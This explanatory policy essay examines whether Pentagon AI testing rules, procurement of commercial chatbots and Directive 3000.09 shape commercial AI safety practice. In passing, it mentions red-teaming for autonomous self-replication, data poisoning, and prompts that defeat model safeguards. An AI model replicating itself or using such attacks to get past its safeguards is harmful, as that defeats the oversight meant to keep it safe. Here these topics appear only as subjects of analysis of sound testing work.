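# Do US Defense Testing Rules Shape How AI Companies Make Commercial AI Safe?

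## How the Pentagon tests AI and who supplies it

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has rules for testing the artificial intelligence (AI) it buys. Much of it now comes from companies whose main customers are civilians. People use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to draft emails, and versions of the same products run on military networks. Palantir, a software company, built Anthropic's model Claude into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, where it ranked possible targets by importance, according to Air Force Times. A company that sells the same or closely related AI to military and civilian customers is a dual-use supplier.

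A supplier that has to satisfy military testers might apply their methods to its civilian product and make it safer. The military might instead accept the product with whatever checks the company already runs, or the two sides might hardly affect each other. If defense testing does affect civilian products, the Pentagon is in effect a safety regulator for AI that the public uses, though no law gave it that job.

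In December 2025, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial chatbots, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, and the Pentagon promised users of the military ChatGPT "a familiar commercial experience." In September, more than 2 million people used the portal in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

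### What testing means

Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it meets its requirements and works for its users. In a hypothetical example, the Army requires a program that searches drone photographs for vehicles to find at least 90 percent of them (its recall) and to be right in at least 90 percent of its alarms (its precision). Testers run the program on 1,000 photographs, 200 of which contain one vehicle each. It finds 180 vehicles and raises 20 false alarms, so its recall and precision are both 90 percent. Checking that a system matches its specification, as the testers did here, is called verification.

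Validation checks whether a system does what its users need, and the same program may fail it. Suppose a day's flying yields 10,000 photographs, of which only 100 show a vehicle. At the same error rates as before, the program finds 90 of them but also raises about 250 false alarms on the 9,900 empty photographs. An analyst must then check about 340 alarms, nearly three-quarters of which are false. Whoever wrote the specification assumed that one photograph in five would show a vehicle, but in the field only one in a hundred does.

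Assurance is broader than either check. It means evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. For the vehicle finder, that would include the test results, a record of the photographs it was trained on, the weather and camera angles it can handle, and a plan for monitoring its performance once soldiers rely on it. In *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, describes the aim as "justified confidence." The stated use matters a lot, because an argument that justifies confidence in the finder for drone photographs at noon does little to justify it for satellite images at dusk.

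The Air Force ran into this problem with an experimental target recognizer, which Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described in a 2021 Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The recognizer was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When given data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. A user who saw only the confidence score would not have known it was failing. Simpson blamed the training data.

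Testers try to catch such failures at two stages. Developmental testing happens during design, when faults are still easy to fix. Engineers blur the photographs, change the angle, retrain the model and measure again. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) urges government testers to join at the start, because many AI components are impossible to test exhaustively. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can disrupt them, and their inner workings are often opaque.

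In operational testing, real users try the finished system under realistic conditions. For the vehicle finder, that means tired analysts, a poor data link and an opponent who hides trucks under netting. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs this stage for AI, calls for test data that the developers never see. This data must not share any items with the training data, and it must allow for misleading or faulty inputs. Testers also check whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it goes wrong.

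Accuracy can vary widely with conditions. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old and may not describe the current system.

The vehicle finder is also a fair example because the Pentagon developed its testing methods around systems like it. The Department of Defense's manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The department's guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions. The shared software tools that CDAO built for testers began with image classification and object detection. In 2024, CDAO did add a generative AI version to its Responsible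 AI Toolkit, a set of assessments for applying the Pentagon's ethical principles. Even so, the most detailed instructions for testers fit image recognition best, while the best-known dual-use suppliers sell chatbots and agents.

### The offices involved

CDAO writes guidance and builds tools. Its four testing frameworks (CDAO, 2024) cover the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who work with it, and performance in realistic missions. CDAO also buys AI and promotes its use, so the same office has reasons both to move quickly and to test carefully. In fall 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, though its testing documents still carry the older name. Its programs continue as before, but *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's redesigned website now lists only two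 officials, so outsiders cannot easily learn who is responsible for a system such as Maven.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is separate from the Pentagon's purchasing offices. The director sets policy for operational testing, reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and rules on exceptions for programs on a special oversight list. Each military service has its own operational test agency, and these agencies run most of the tests rather than the director's staff.

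The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in Silicon Valley in 2015, looks for commercial technology with a military use and pays for trials of it. It brings in new suppliers but has no general power to certify that their products are safe.

Program offices run individual purchases and are responsible for their cost and schedule. Under the Department of Defense's manual, a program manager must get testers access to a model's training data and technical specifications. The manual applies to the Pentagon's own organizations, so a company has to hand these over only if a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to commit the government, puts that duty into an agreement the company signs.

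### Buying a product or commissioning a weapon

When the Pentagon commissions a missile, it writes the requirements, pays for the development and follows the design for years. Government testers can ask for changes while engineers are still designing the missile, and the maker has strong reason to agree because it has few other buyers.

By the time a military program office considers a commercial AI model, the company has already chosen the training data, run its own tests and released the model to the public, so most of the developmental stage is over. US purchasing rules have favored buying commercial products since the 1990s. For most of that time, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, told buyers of commercial goods to rely on the seller's quality assurance instead of government inspection and testing before delivery, unless inspection during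 production was customary in that market. This approach makes less sense for a language model that the military plans to use for work no civilian customer does than for office chairs and laptops, whose defects thousands of other customers have already found.

Testers also have a harder time getting information about commercial AI. Under the Department of Defense's manual, they should seek training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the settings used in training. Commercial developers guard this information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the developers it met would describe their training data only in general terms and considered the details proprietary.

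Congress also allows the Pentagon to fund research and prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are not standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. A successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition if the original award was competitive. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply, so the two sides negotiate intellectual property, access to data and testing. This flexibility attracts companies that would not accept ordinary defense contracting. It also lets officials require demanding tests without waiting for a new regulation, or leave them out if they are in a hurry.

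### The suppliers

General model companies are one of the two kinds of company that matter most here. They make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of their time, and adapt them for many customers. On July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps. Each award has a ceiling of $200 million, which limits what the Pentagon may spend but does not oblige it to spend anything. CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first."

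*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) described the awards as two-year contracts for prototypes. In its June 2025 notice, the Pentagon called the OpenAI award a prototype other transaction agreement. CDAO's July announcement did not name the legal form of the four awards or set out any tests the models had to pass. Announcements rarely include such terms, so the omission proves little. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) pointed out that the Pentagon did not specify the missions either. Without a mission, a tester has no stated use to test against. xAI received an award even though, as Albon also noted, Grok had recently produced a run of racist and antisemitic comments after an update.

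Makers of autonomous systems build drones, vehicles and the software that steers them. Skydio sells drones to utilities, police departments and the Army, and Applied Intuition sells simulation and autonomy software to carmakers and the military. Their products look more like the equipment that defense testers know, since a drone has a range and a failure rate and can physically crash. The Pentagon's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) gives this group separate advice on developmental testing of autonomous systems. A system that selects and attacks targets also comes under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. If defense testing shapes civilian products anywhere, a likely place is a company that sells nearly the same drone to a power utility and an infantry unit.

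Some models reach the military through another company, as Claude did through Palantir. The developer may then have no direct agreement with the program office whose testers want to examine the model.

### Mission testing and commercial safety testing

Commercial safety practice is what AI companies do to find and reduce harm from their civilian products. The main methods in GAO's review were benchmark tests, reviews by mixed teams of specialists, usage and safety policies, monitoring after release, and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Several developers told GAO that their red teams looked at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking ability, and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. GAO did not judge how well these practices worked.

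Misuse tests focus on the most dangerous users. A company with hundreds of millions of customers cannot know what each of them wants, so it checks whether anyone could get serious help with a weapon or an attack. A defense tester starts with a known group of users and checks whether the system helps them do their job. A chatbot that refuses every question about explosives may therefore do well on a misuse test but be useless to a bomb disposal team. Similarly, the vehicle finder could meet all of the Army's needs, but its test results would provide no information about biological weapons.

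Security approval is a separate check. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil "after months of security testing," according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The portal's models have cleared Impact Level 5, a Pentagon authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns whether data is safe in the system, and a model in a secure system can still summarize a supply report wrongly.

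Defense and commercial testing do overlap, though. The Department of Defense's manual calls for tests against data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and against inputs designed to fool the model. GAO found commercial developers working on poisoning and on similar attacks through prompts. Both sides also monitor systems after release. A defense requirement could most easily spread to civilian products in these areas, because one test can serve both military and civilian customers. Influence is also hardest to prove in these areas, because a company with a large civilian business had its own reasons to run the test.

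### Four possible outcomes

Defense testing rules may improve AI companies' civilian safety practices. The useful measure is carry-over, meaning a change in a supplier's civilian practice that would not have happened without a defense requirement. Good evidence would be a contract that required a test the company had not been running, followed by the same test on the civilian product, with documents or staff accounts connecting the two. If companies with defense contracts adopted the test and similar companies without them did not, ordinary market pressure would be a less likely explanation. A Pentagon supplier's red-teaming of its public chatbot is not evidence of carry-over by itself, because the company might have done it without a defense requirement.

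The military may adopt weaker commercial norms. If so, we would expect some program offices to accept a company's own test report where Pentagon guidance calls for independent testing, or to field a model without testing it in its intended mission. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, which makes this worth looking for. But a commercial norm counts as weaker only when compared with a military norm for the same risk. A company may test its model very well for biological weapons risks, for example, but those tests can't replace a trial with intelligence analysts.

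Commercial norms may also be stricter than the military's own. A supplier may forbid uses that the law allows the armed forces, or test for dangers that no defense rule mentions. The evidence would be which of the supplier's limits remained in the contract after negotiation and which ones officials had removed. The dispute that kept Claude off GenAI.mil began over such limits. Limits on use are different from tests, and a company can be strict about one and lax about the other.

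Military and civilian AI work may instead stay separate. A supplier might keep a military version with its own staff, safeguards and test records, while the civilian product develops as it otherwise would have. Separate teams and a civilian testing program that stayed the same after a large defense award would suggest this. A lack of evidence of influence would not be enough to show separation, because classified test results and confidential contracts could hide influence in either direction. The answer may also differ between suppliers. A drone maker may reuse an Army test on the model it sells to utilities while a chatbot company changes nothing.

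## Three answers and the reasoning behind them

Writers on military AI disagree about whether defense testing improves commercial practice, gives way to it, or has little effect on it. Each answer depends on several things happening in order, so it can be wrong if just one of them doesn't happen.

### Defense requirements raise commercial practice

The argument starts with the US military, which *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) calls the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion. Companies that want some of that money have to meet the military's purchasing standards.

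Suppose a Pentagon contract requires a supplier to show how its model behaves after someone has corrupted the training data. The supplier hires engineers to run that test, writes software to automate it and sets up a record-keeping system. When the company prepares a civilian release a few months later, reusing the test costs less than running two separate processes, so it applies the test to both products. Competitors who want the same contracts do the same, and eventually civilian customers expect the test too.

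Matthew Schoemaker makes this case in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He writes that companies which build processes to satisfy government buyers "often pass these requirements onto the commercial side of their business as well." His model is a cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, that spread far beyond government suppliers. He wants stricter requirements for riskier AI. He notes that under the White House guidance of 2024, a robot arm that sorts parts on an assembly line faced the same minimum practices as AI that guides a missile. Under his proposal, outside auditors would check the riskier systems and the government would make the final decision, because suppliers who vouched for their own cybersecurity had missed basic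 controls.

Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that buyers can still influence a system's design if they state requirements before awarding the contract. Engineers choose the training data, architecture and test methods early, and changing them later is expensive. Allenhöfer would exclude any product that fails checkable criteria drawn from the law of armed conflict, then give extra credit for qualities such as robustness and traceability, so companies that had invested in assurance would win more often. The contract would also require the maker to accept a new review whenever the system changed substantially.

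This works best for a system the military commissions. With a finished commercial model, a published requirement could influence only the next version. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) want governments to publish such expectations, including acceptable error rates and test protocols, so that suppliers can design for them from the start. They think procurement can make military AI more responsible, but "only if deliberately structured to do so." Their proposals cover AI for military operations but not for support work such as logistics and personnel management, so they would not apply to much of the office work that people do on GenAI.mil.

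Allenhöfer also expects something like the "Brussels Effect," in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide because one product is simpler to make than several. If several large military buyers used similar criteria, defense manufacturers would have reason to follow them in all the products they sell abroad. That would spread a standard from one country's weapons to another's. The standard would also have to spread from military products to civilian ones to reach a public chatbot, and for that step the argument relies on Schoemaker's claim, which he takes from cybersecurity.

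Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, doubts that contracts can do this much. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she objects that agreements with individual suppliers "bind only the parties who signed them." What each side can enforce depends on the type of agreement and on whether the developer supplies the model directly or inside another company's platform. She was writing about limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but tests have the same problem, since OpenAI's agreement to run one would not oblige Google to do the same.

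The $916 billion also overstates the Pentagon's leverage, since most of it goes to pay, fuel, ships and other things that chatbot companies don't sell. Schoemaker puts federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year and AI's share in 2022 at $3.3 billion, which is less than half of one percent. AI spending has grown since then, but a company still weighs the cost of a test against the contract on offer, which in July 2025 was at most $200 million for each of four frontier developers.

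Reusing military tests on civilian products is the step most likely to fail. A test of what a drone does when it loses its radio link is useful to both an infantry unit and a power utility. But testing whether a chatbot summarizes intercepted messages accurately does little for a student who wants help with an essay, so the company has no reason to repeat that test on the civilian version. Even a strict, well-enforced requirement could therefore affect only the military product.

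Requirements that spread do not necessarily improve safety, either, because a powerful buyer can use its contracts to spread demands for fewer restrictions as well as for more tests. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observed that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic prompted the article. Anthropic had refused an "any lawful use" term, which lets the military use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's own usage policy says. Tillipman notes that by March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a similar clause for its contracts.

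### The military takes on commercial norms

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, fear that AI companies are influencing defense testing, rather than the reverse. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that these companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering and changed their meanings. They call this "safety revisionism" and think it leads the military to approve systems that older standards would reject.

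They begin with who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern technological risk analysis. In his account, engineers estimate the likelihood and harm of an accident, and society decides how much harm to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No public body has set a comparable limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies have set their own instead.

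Safety engineers write such limits as numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective function may fail when needed. At the lowest level it may fail 1 to 10 times in 100, and at the highest, 1 to 10 times in 100,000. A team building an emergency shutdown system therefore knows what it has to demonstrate. In their frameworks, AI companies claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe," but they don't define such a catastrophe or give a figure for how unlikely it must be.

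They argue that the term "safety case" has changed in a similar way. Engineers use it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Someone else has already decided what counts as acceptable. In Google DeepMind's framework, as they read it, the safety case helps to set that standard, so the company chooses the standard it has to meet.

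They mainly argue that safety depends on context. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, rather than certifying vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, neither a general benchmark nor a red-team exercise can show that a language model is fit to recommend targets. The danger is that a Pentagon official could read "safety case" in a company's documents, assume the term has its traditional meaning and approve the system.

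Khlaaf and Myers West predict that low military standards will return to civilian life, in areas such as policing or the energy supply. They write that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones "(and vice versa)." They agree with Schoemaker that practices spread from defense to civilian work, but disagree about whether those practices are good. They offer little support for this step, citing only a 2018 presentation whose title, "NATO use of civil standards," refers to the military adopting civilian standards.

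The weakest part of the argument is the claim that company tests replace military ones. A model can go through both, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be constructive when they draw on systematic safety methods. Replacement happens only if an official accepts the company's test instead of a trial in the intended mission. Their main Pentagon example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They say the task force relied on broad capability tests and was replaced by a rapid experimentation unit, and that the public knows little about that unit's testing methods. Company tests may have replaced military ones in this case, but the example doesn't show that they did.

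Older standards would also need a lot of work before testers could apply them to a chatbot. Testers can check whether a shutdown valve closes, but with an intelligence summary, people first have to agree on whether a missing detail or a misleading emphasis counts as a failure. Khlaaf and Myers West add that neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data. Models have improved too much since April 2025 for that claim to be very convincing, but the argument about context doesn't depend on it.

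Jordan Kane, an AI fellow with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, raise a similar worry on practical grounds. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), they say they think many of the Pentagon's barriers to adopting AI were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon removed them without building the capacity to check the AI it was adopting.

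Generative models do many tasks and change every few months, so a single test before purchase soon goes out of date. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of release. On May 1, 2026, it raised the number of suppliers authorized to provide such models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Meanwhile, the offices that might have tested the models were losing staff. An evaluator with 30 days, eight suppliers and too few engineers will tend to accept each supplier's own test results for the product it is selling, an arrangement that Kane and Chaudhry call "rent-a-bench."

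Kane and Chaudhry think NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security agencies, makes this worse. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict what the government can do with their AI. Kane and Chaudhry see this as an incentive to pick the suppliers with the fewest limits at a time when the Pentagon can't independently verify what any of them delivers.

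They don't ask for a slowdown, arguing that good testing speeds adoption because commanders use systems that have passed a test they trust, while troops work around systems they distrust. Trusting a system too much is also dangerous. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries over Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to accept the system's output. Language models lack the Patriot's narrow purpose and decades of testing.

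Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval by granting it provisionally by default to models that change often. But they would not loosen the separate check on whether a model does what its supplier claims. They want independent centers in universities and federally funded research institutions to repeat that check for every new version, and to measure how carefully people review a model's output at wartime pace.

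Other critics agree with parts of this diagnosis. *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that officials' capacity for oversight is falling further behind their power to waive rules, as retirements and buyouts shrink the purchasing workforce. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill objects that Congress's annual defense bill would roll back testing requirements that check contractors' promises.

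A shortage of testers is different from a change of norms, though. If Congress paid for more testers, the reliance Kane and Chaudhry describe could end within a few years. More money would not help with the problem Khlaaf and Myers West describe, because the officials in their account believe the company's tests are the right ones. A supplier's conflict of interest makes its tests hard to trust, but they may still be better than anything a depleted office could manage in 30 days.

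### The argument for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the military to adopt commercial habits and regards slow testing as a danger in itself. In a November 2025 speech to defense executives, he said the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*. The Pentagon would accept a greater chance of buying something flawed so that troops would be less likely to fight without something they need. The Independent quoted him as saying that an "85% solution" today is "infinitely better than an unachievable 100% solution" that never leaves testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* makes clear that the percentage refers to the share of requirements met, not how often a system is right.

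Suppose crews on a supply route spot 70 of every 100 roadside bombs. A new detector would raise that to 80 now, and another year of development and testing would raise it to 90. If the Pentagon waits, crews that year will miss 10 more of every 100 bombs than they would have with the unfinished detector. If it sends the detector out now, crews can report the bombs it misses, and engineers may reach 90 sooner than they would in a laboratory.

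The enemy also adapts during a long test. Goussac and Boulanin describe how Russian jamming breaks the radio links that operators need to steer drones. Ukraine responded with drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. This kind of advantage can disappear within months as the other side finds a countermeasure. A drone tested for two years against old jamming equipment might be useless by the time it reaches the front.

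Software engineers have made a related argument for decades. In 1988, Barry Boehm published his "spiral" model, in which developers build a version, evaluate it, revise it and repeat the cycle, instead of moving once through a fixed sequence from requirements to delivery. Britain's Ministry of Defence made spiral development its default in 2024. Hegseth made much the same complaint in January 2026, when he said the Pentagon's old approach "assumes that technology moves in a linear way," as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Kane and Chaudhry don't side with Hegseth on testing, but they provide some of the best evidence for his complaint. A security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, and by then the version under review may already be obsolete.

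Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that speed and safety need not conflict. He reads NSPM-11 as requiring both. Agencies would test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. Kane and Chaudhry reply that the memorandum named no office to do this and directed no money to it.

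The argument for fielding systems quickly depends on feedback. Suppose crews come to rely on the bomb detector and stop looking for bombs themselves, and on a road with different soil it finds only 60 bombs in 100. They are worse off than they were without it. Fast fielding corrects this only if someone records the misses, traces them to the soil and sends out a new version. An explosion is hard to overlook, but an error in a list of targets or an omission from an intelligence summary may never be discovered, in which case the engineers won't know to fix it.

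An 85 percent solution also makes sense only if the buyer knows which 15 percent is missing, which requires testing. Boehm's method includes an evaluation in every loop. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tillipman, goes further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means getting a model to do what people intend. The strategy's claim may hold for a program that drafts emails but not for one that ranks targets.

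### The two stay largely separate

Few writers argue for separation directly, and most of the case for it comes from work on other questions. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay argues that commercial success may be a poor guide to how AI will perform in combat, because AI needs many opportunities for training and wars are rare and unpredictable. Companies also operate under the rule of law, which gives them a stability that armies at war lack. If he is right, defense and commercial testers are looking for different failures, and neither group has much use for the other's results.

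Khlaaf and Myers West's point about context supports the same conclusion. If a safety argument holds only for a specific use, proving a model fit for intelligence analysts shows almost nothing about the version that teenagers use. If the military version ran on classified networks, engineers working on the commercial version might never see the test results, and they would keep responding to complaints, lawsuits and sales in their own market.

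Both versions may run on the same underlying model, which is a difficulty for this account. Khlaaf and Myers West raise this as a security concern, because an attacker who corrupts a commercial model may also reach the military systems that depend on it. Fixes could spread the same way. If defense testers found a prompt that defeated the model's safeguards, the company might retrain the shared model, and the public would get the fix without knowing where it came from. Separate offices are therefore weaker evidence than separate models would be that the two versions don't affect each other.

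Defense and commercial practice could also look alike because both drew on the same civilian work. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists among the sources for the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI, and IEEE 7000, an engineering association's standard for addressing ethical concerns during design. The toolkit recommends more than 70 software tools, most of them industry-standard and open-source. If a company adopts NIST's framework to reassure banks, and the Pentagon bases its guidance on the same document, both will keep similar records of risks. An observer who knows only about the company's defense contract could easily credit the Pentagon for the company's practices.

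One way to check for Pentagon influence is to find a Pentagon requirement that the civilian source lacks and see whether it later appears in the company's civilian work. Few such requirements exist while the Pentagon borrows most of its methods, but this may change. CDAO planned to replace many of the open-source tools with its own. Nguyen notes that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while NSPM-11 moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. If the Pentagon writes more of its own tests, they will be easier to recognize in civilian products.

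Shared use of NIST's framework explains shared vocabulary better than it explains shared tests. The framework is general, and Schoemaker criticizes it for neither requiring anyone to reduce a risk nor sorting risks into levels. Two organizations can both follow it faithfully and test for entirely different things. If a supplier's civilian testing matched a defense requirement down to the thresholds and procedures, the framework would be a poor explanation for the match.

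### Where the answers part

The answer depends largely on whether the rules bind suppliers at all. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the federal government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. If a Pentagon buyer does this and adds no tests, the company has no defense tests to carry over to its civilian product. Schoemaker's argument would then fail at its first step, and the critics' fear that the military accepts commercial practice would look more plausible.

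Officials can also choose not to apply a binding rule. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Someone who shares Hegseth's view could defend a waiver if reports from the field replaced the missing test. Records of faults that troops found and engineers fixed would support that view, and a waiver with no such records would count against it.

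Schoemaker's hope and the fear raised by Khlaaf and Myers West both depend on companies carrying practices from defense work into civilian work, so neither would come true at a company that kept the two separate. A chatbot company might separate them only partly, by giving the military different safeguards on the same underlying model.

Even when civilian practice closely matches defense requirements, the cause may be something else, such as NIST's guidance, pressure from customers, fear of lawsuits or the convictions of a company's own staff. Timing helps narrow the explanations, because a company that ran a test before it had any defense business did not learn it from the Pentagon. A defense contract might still have kept managers from cutting the test.

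The last disagreement is over whether the government or the AI companies have more bargaining power. A February 2026 essay in Lawfare argued that Anthropic's refusal could not constrain the government, which would buy unrestricted AI from someone else. Nguyen stresses the government's dependence on a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from." Tillipman also told Axios that the government needs the AI companies. Both views can be true, because a buyer with eight suppliers may be able to drop any one of them but not all of them. Such a buyer could use its power to insist on tests that no single company would dare refuse, or to remove the limits that companies set for themselves.

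## What the written rules require of a supplier

Most of the Pentagon's AI testing rules are addressed to its own staff and apply to a company only through the company's contracts, so a rule can be mandatory inside the Pentagon without creating any duty for the supplier. Congress or a regulation can also impose duties on contractors directly.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of its policy, binds every organization in the department. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems.

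Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in who picks the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. If an officer marks a column of six tanks on a screen and launches a missile that homes in on them, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead sends a drone to search a valley and destroy any tank of a particular model, the drone is autonomous, because under the directive a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which of them to attack.

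The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Liang (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the "appropriate levels" standard has lacked a clear definition.

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy doesn't cover most of what dual-use suppliers sell to the military, so its exclusions matter more to them than its definitions. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or any system that is not a weapon system. A Skydio camera drone is an unarmed platform, even if it flies itself and infantry use it to find the enemy. An AI agent that breaks into enemy computers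 on its own is a cyber capability, and a chatbot that drafts emails is not a weapon system.

Software that ranks targets, as Maven does, is harder to classify. If officials treat it as part of a weapon system, the weapon is at least semi-autonomous and the testing duties apply. If they treat it as a separate tool for analysts, the last exclusion removes it from the directive. The directive doesn't settle where a weapon system ends, and it refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the term's meaning.

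When a weapon falls under the directive, the testing duties apply however the Pentagon buys it, including through a prototype agreement or as a finished product. Testers check the hardware and software against the specification, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They look for emergent behavior, meaning behavior that nobody designed, and they attack the weapon's computers. If the weapon contains AI, they also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. For example, a drone that starts mistaking a new kind of tractor for a missile launcher would need correction within days.

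Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Suppose an update lets the drone keep searching after it loses its radio link. Testers would have to examine how the drone behaves in that new state and confirm that the update had not weakened any critical safety feature. If the update also changed how the drone moves from one state to another, they might have to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

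The directive gives no figure for how often a weapon may hit the wrong target, so a supplier can't learn from it what error rate would fail. It requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," but not to avoid all risk by never firing. One under secretary oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies for promising safety without defining it in numbers. The Pentagon's public policy on its most dangerous AI doesn't define it in numbers either, although individual programs may set figures in unpublished documents.

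Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Formal development begins after a preliminary design review, so a company may have done much of its design work by then. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields, which implies that a drone a company developed with its own money might go through only the second.

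Before development, the officials verify that the weapon is designed to keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator for more input. They also look at risks to bystanders, the test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Operators must have adequate training and displays they can readily understand, someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the incoming data, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

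To put that file together, a program office would need the maker's explanation of how the weapon selects targets, along with the maker's test records, safety analysis, cybersecurity evidence and update procedure. The directive doesn't list these documents or require the maker to provide them, so officials have to write them into the contract.

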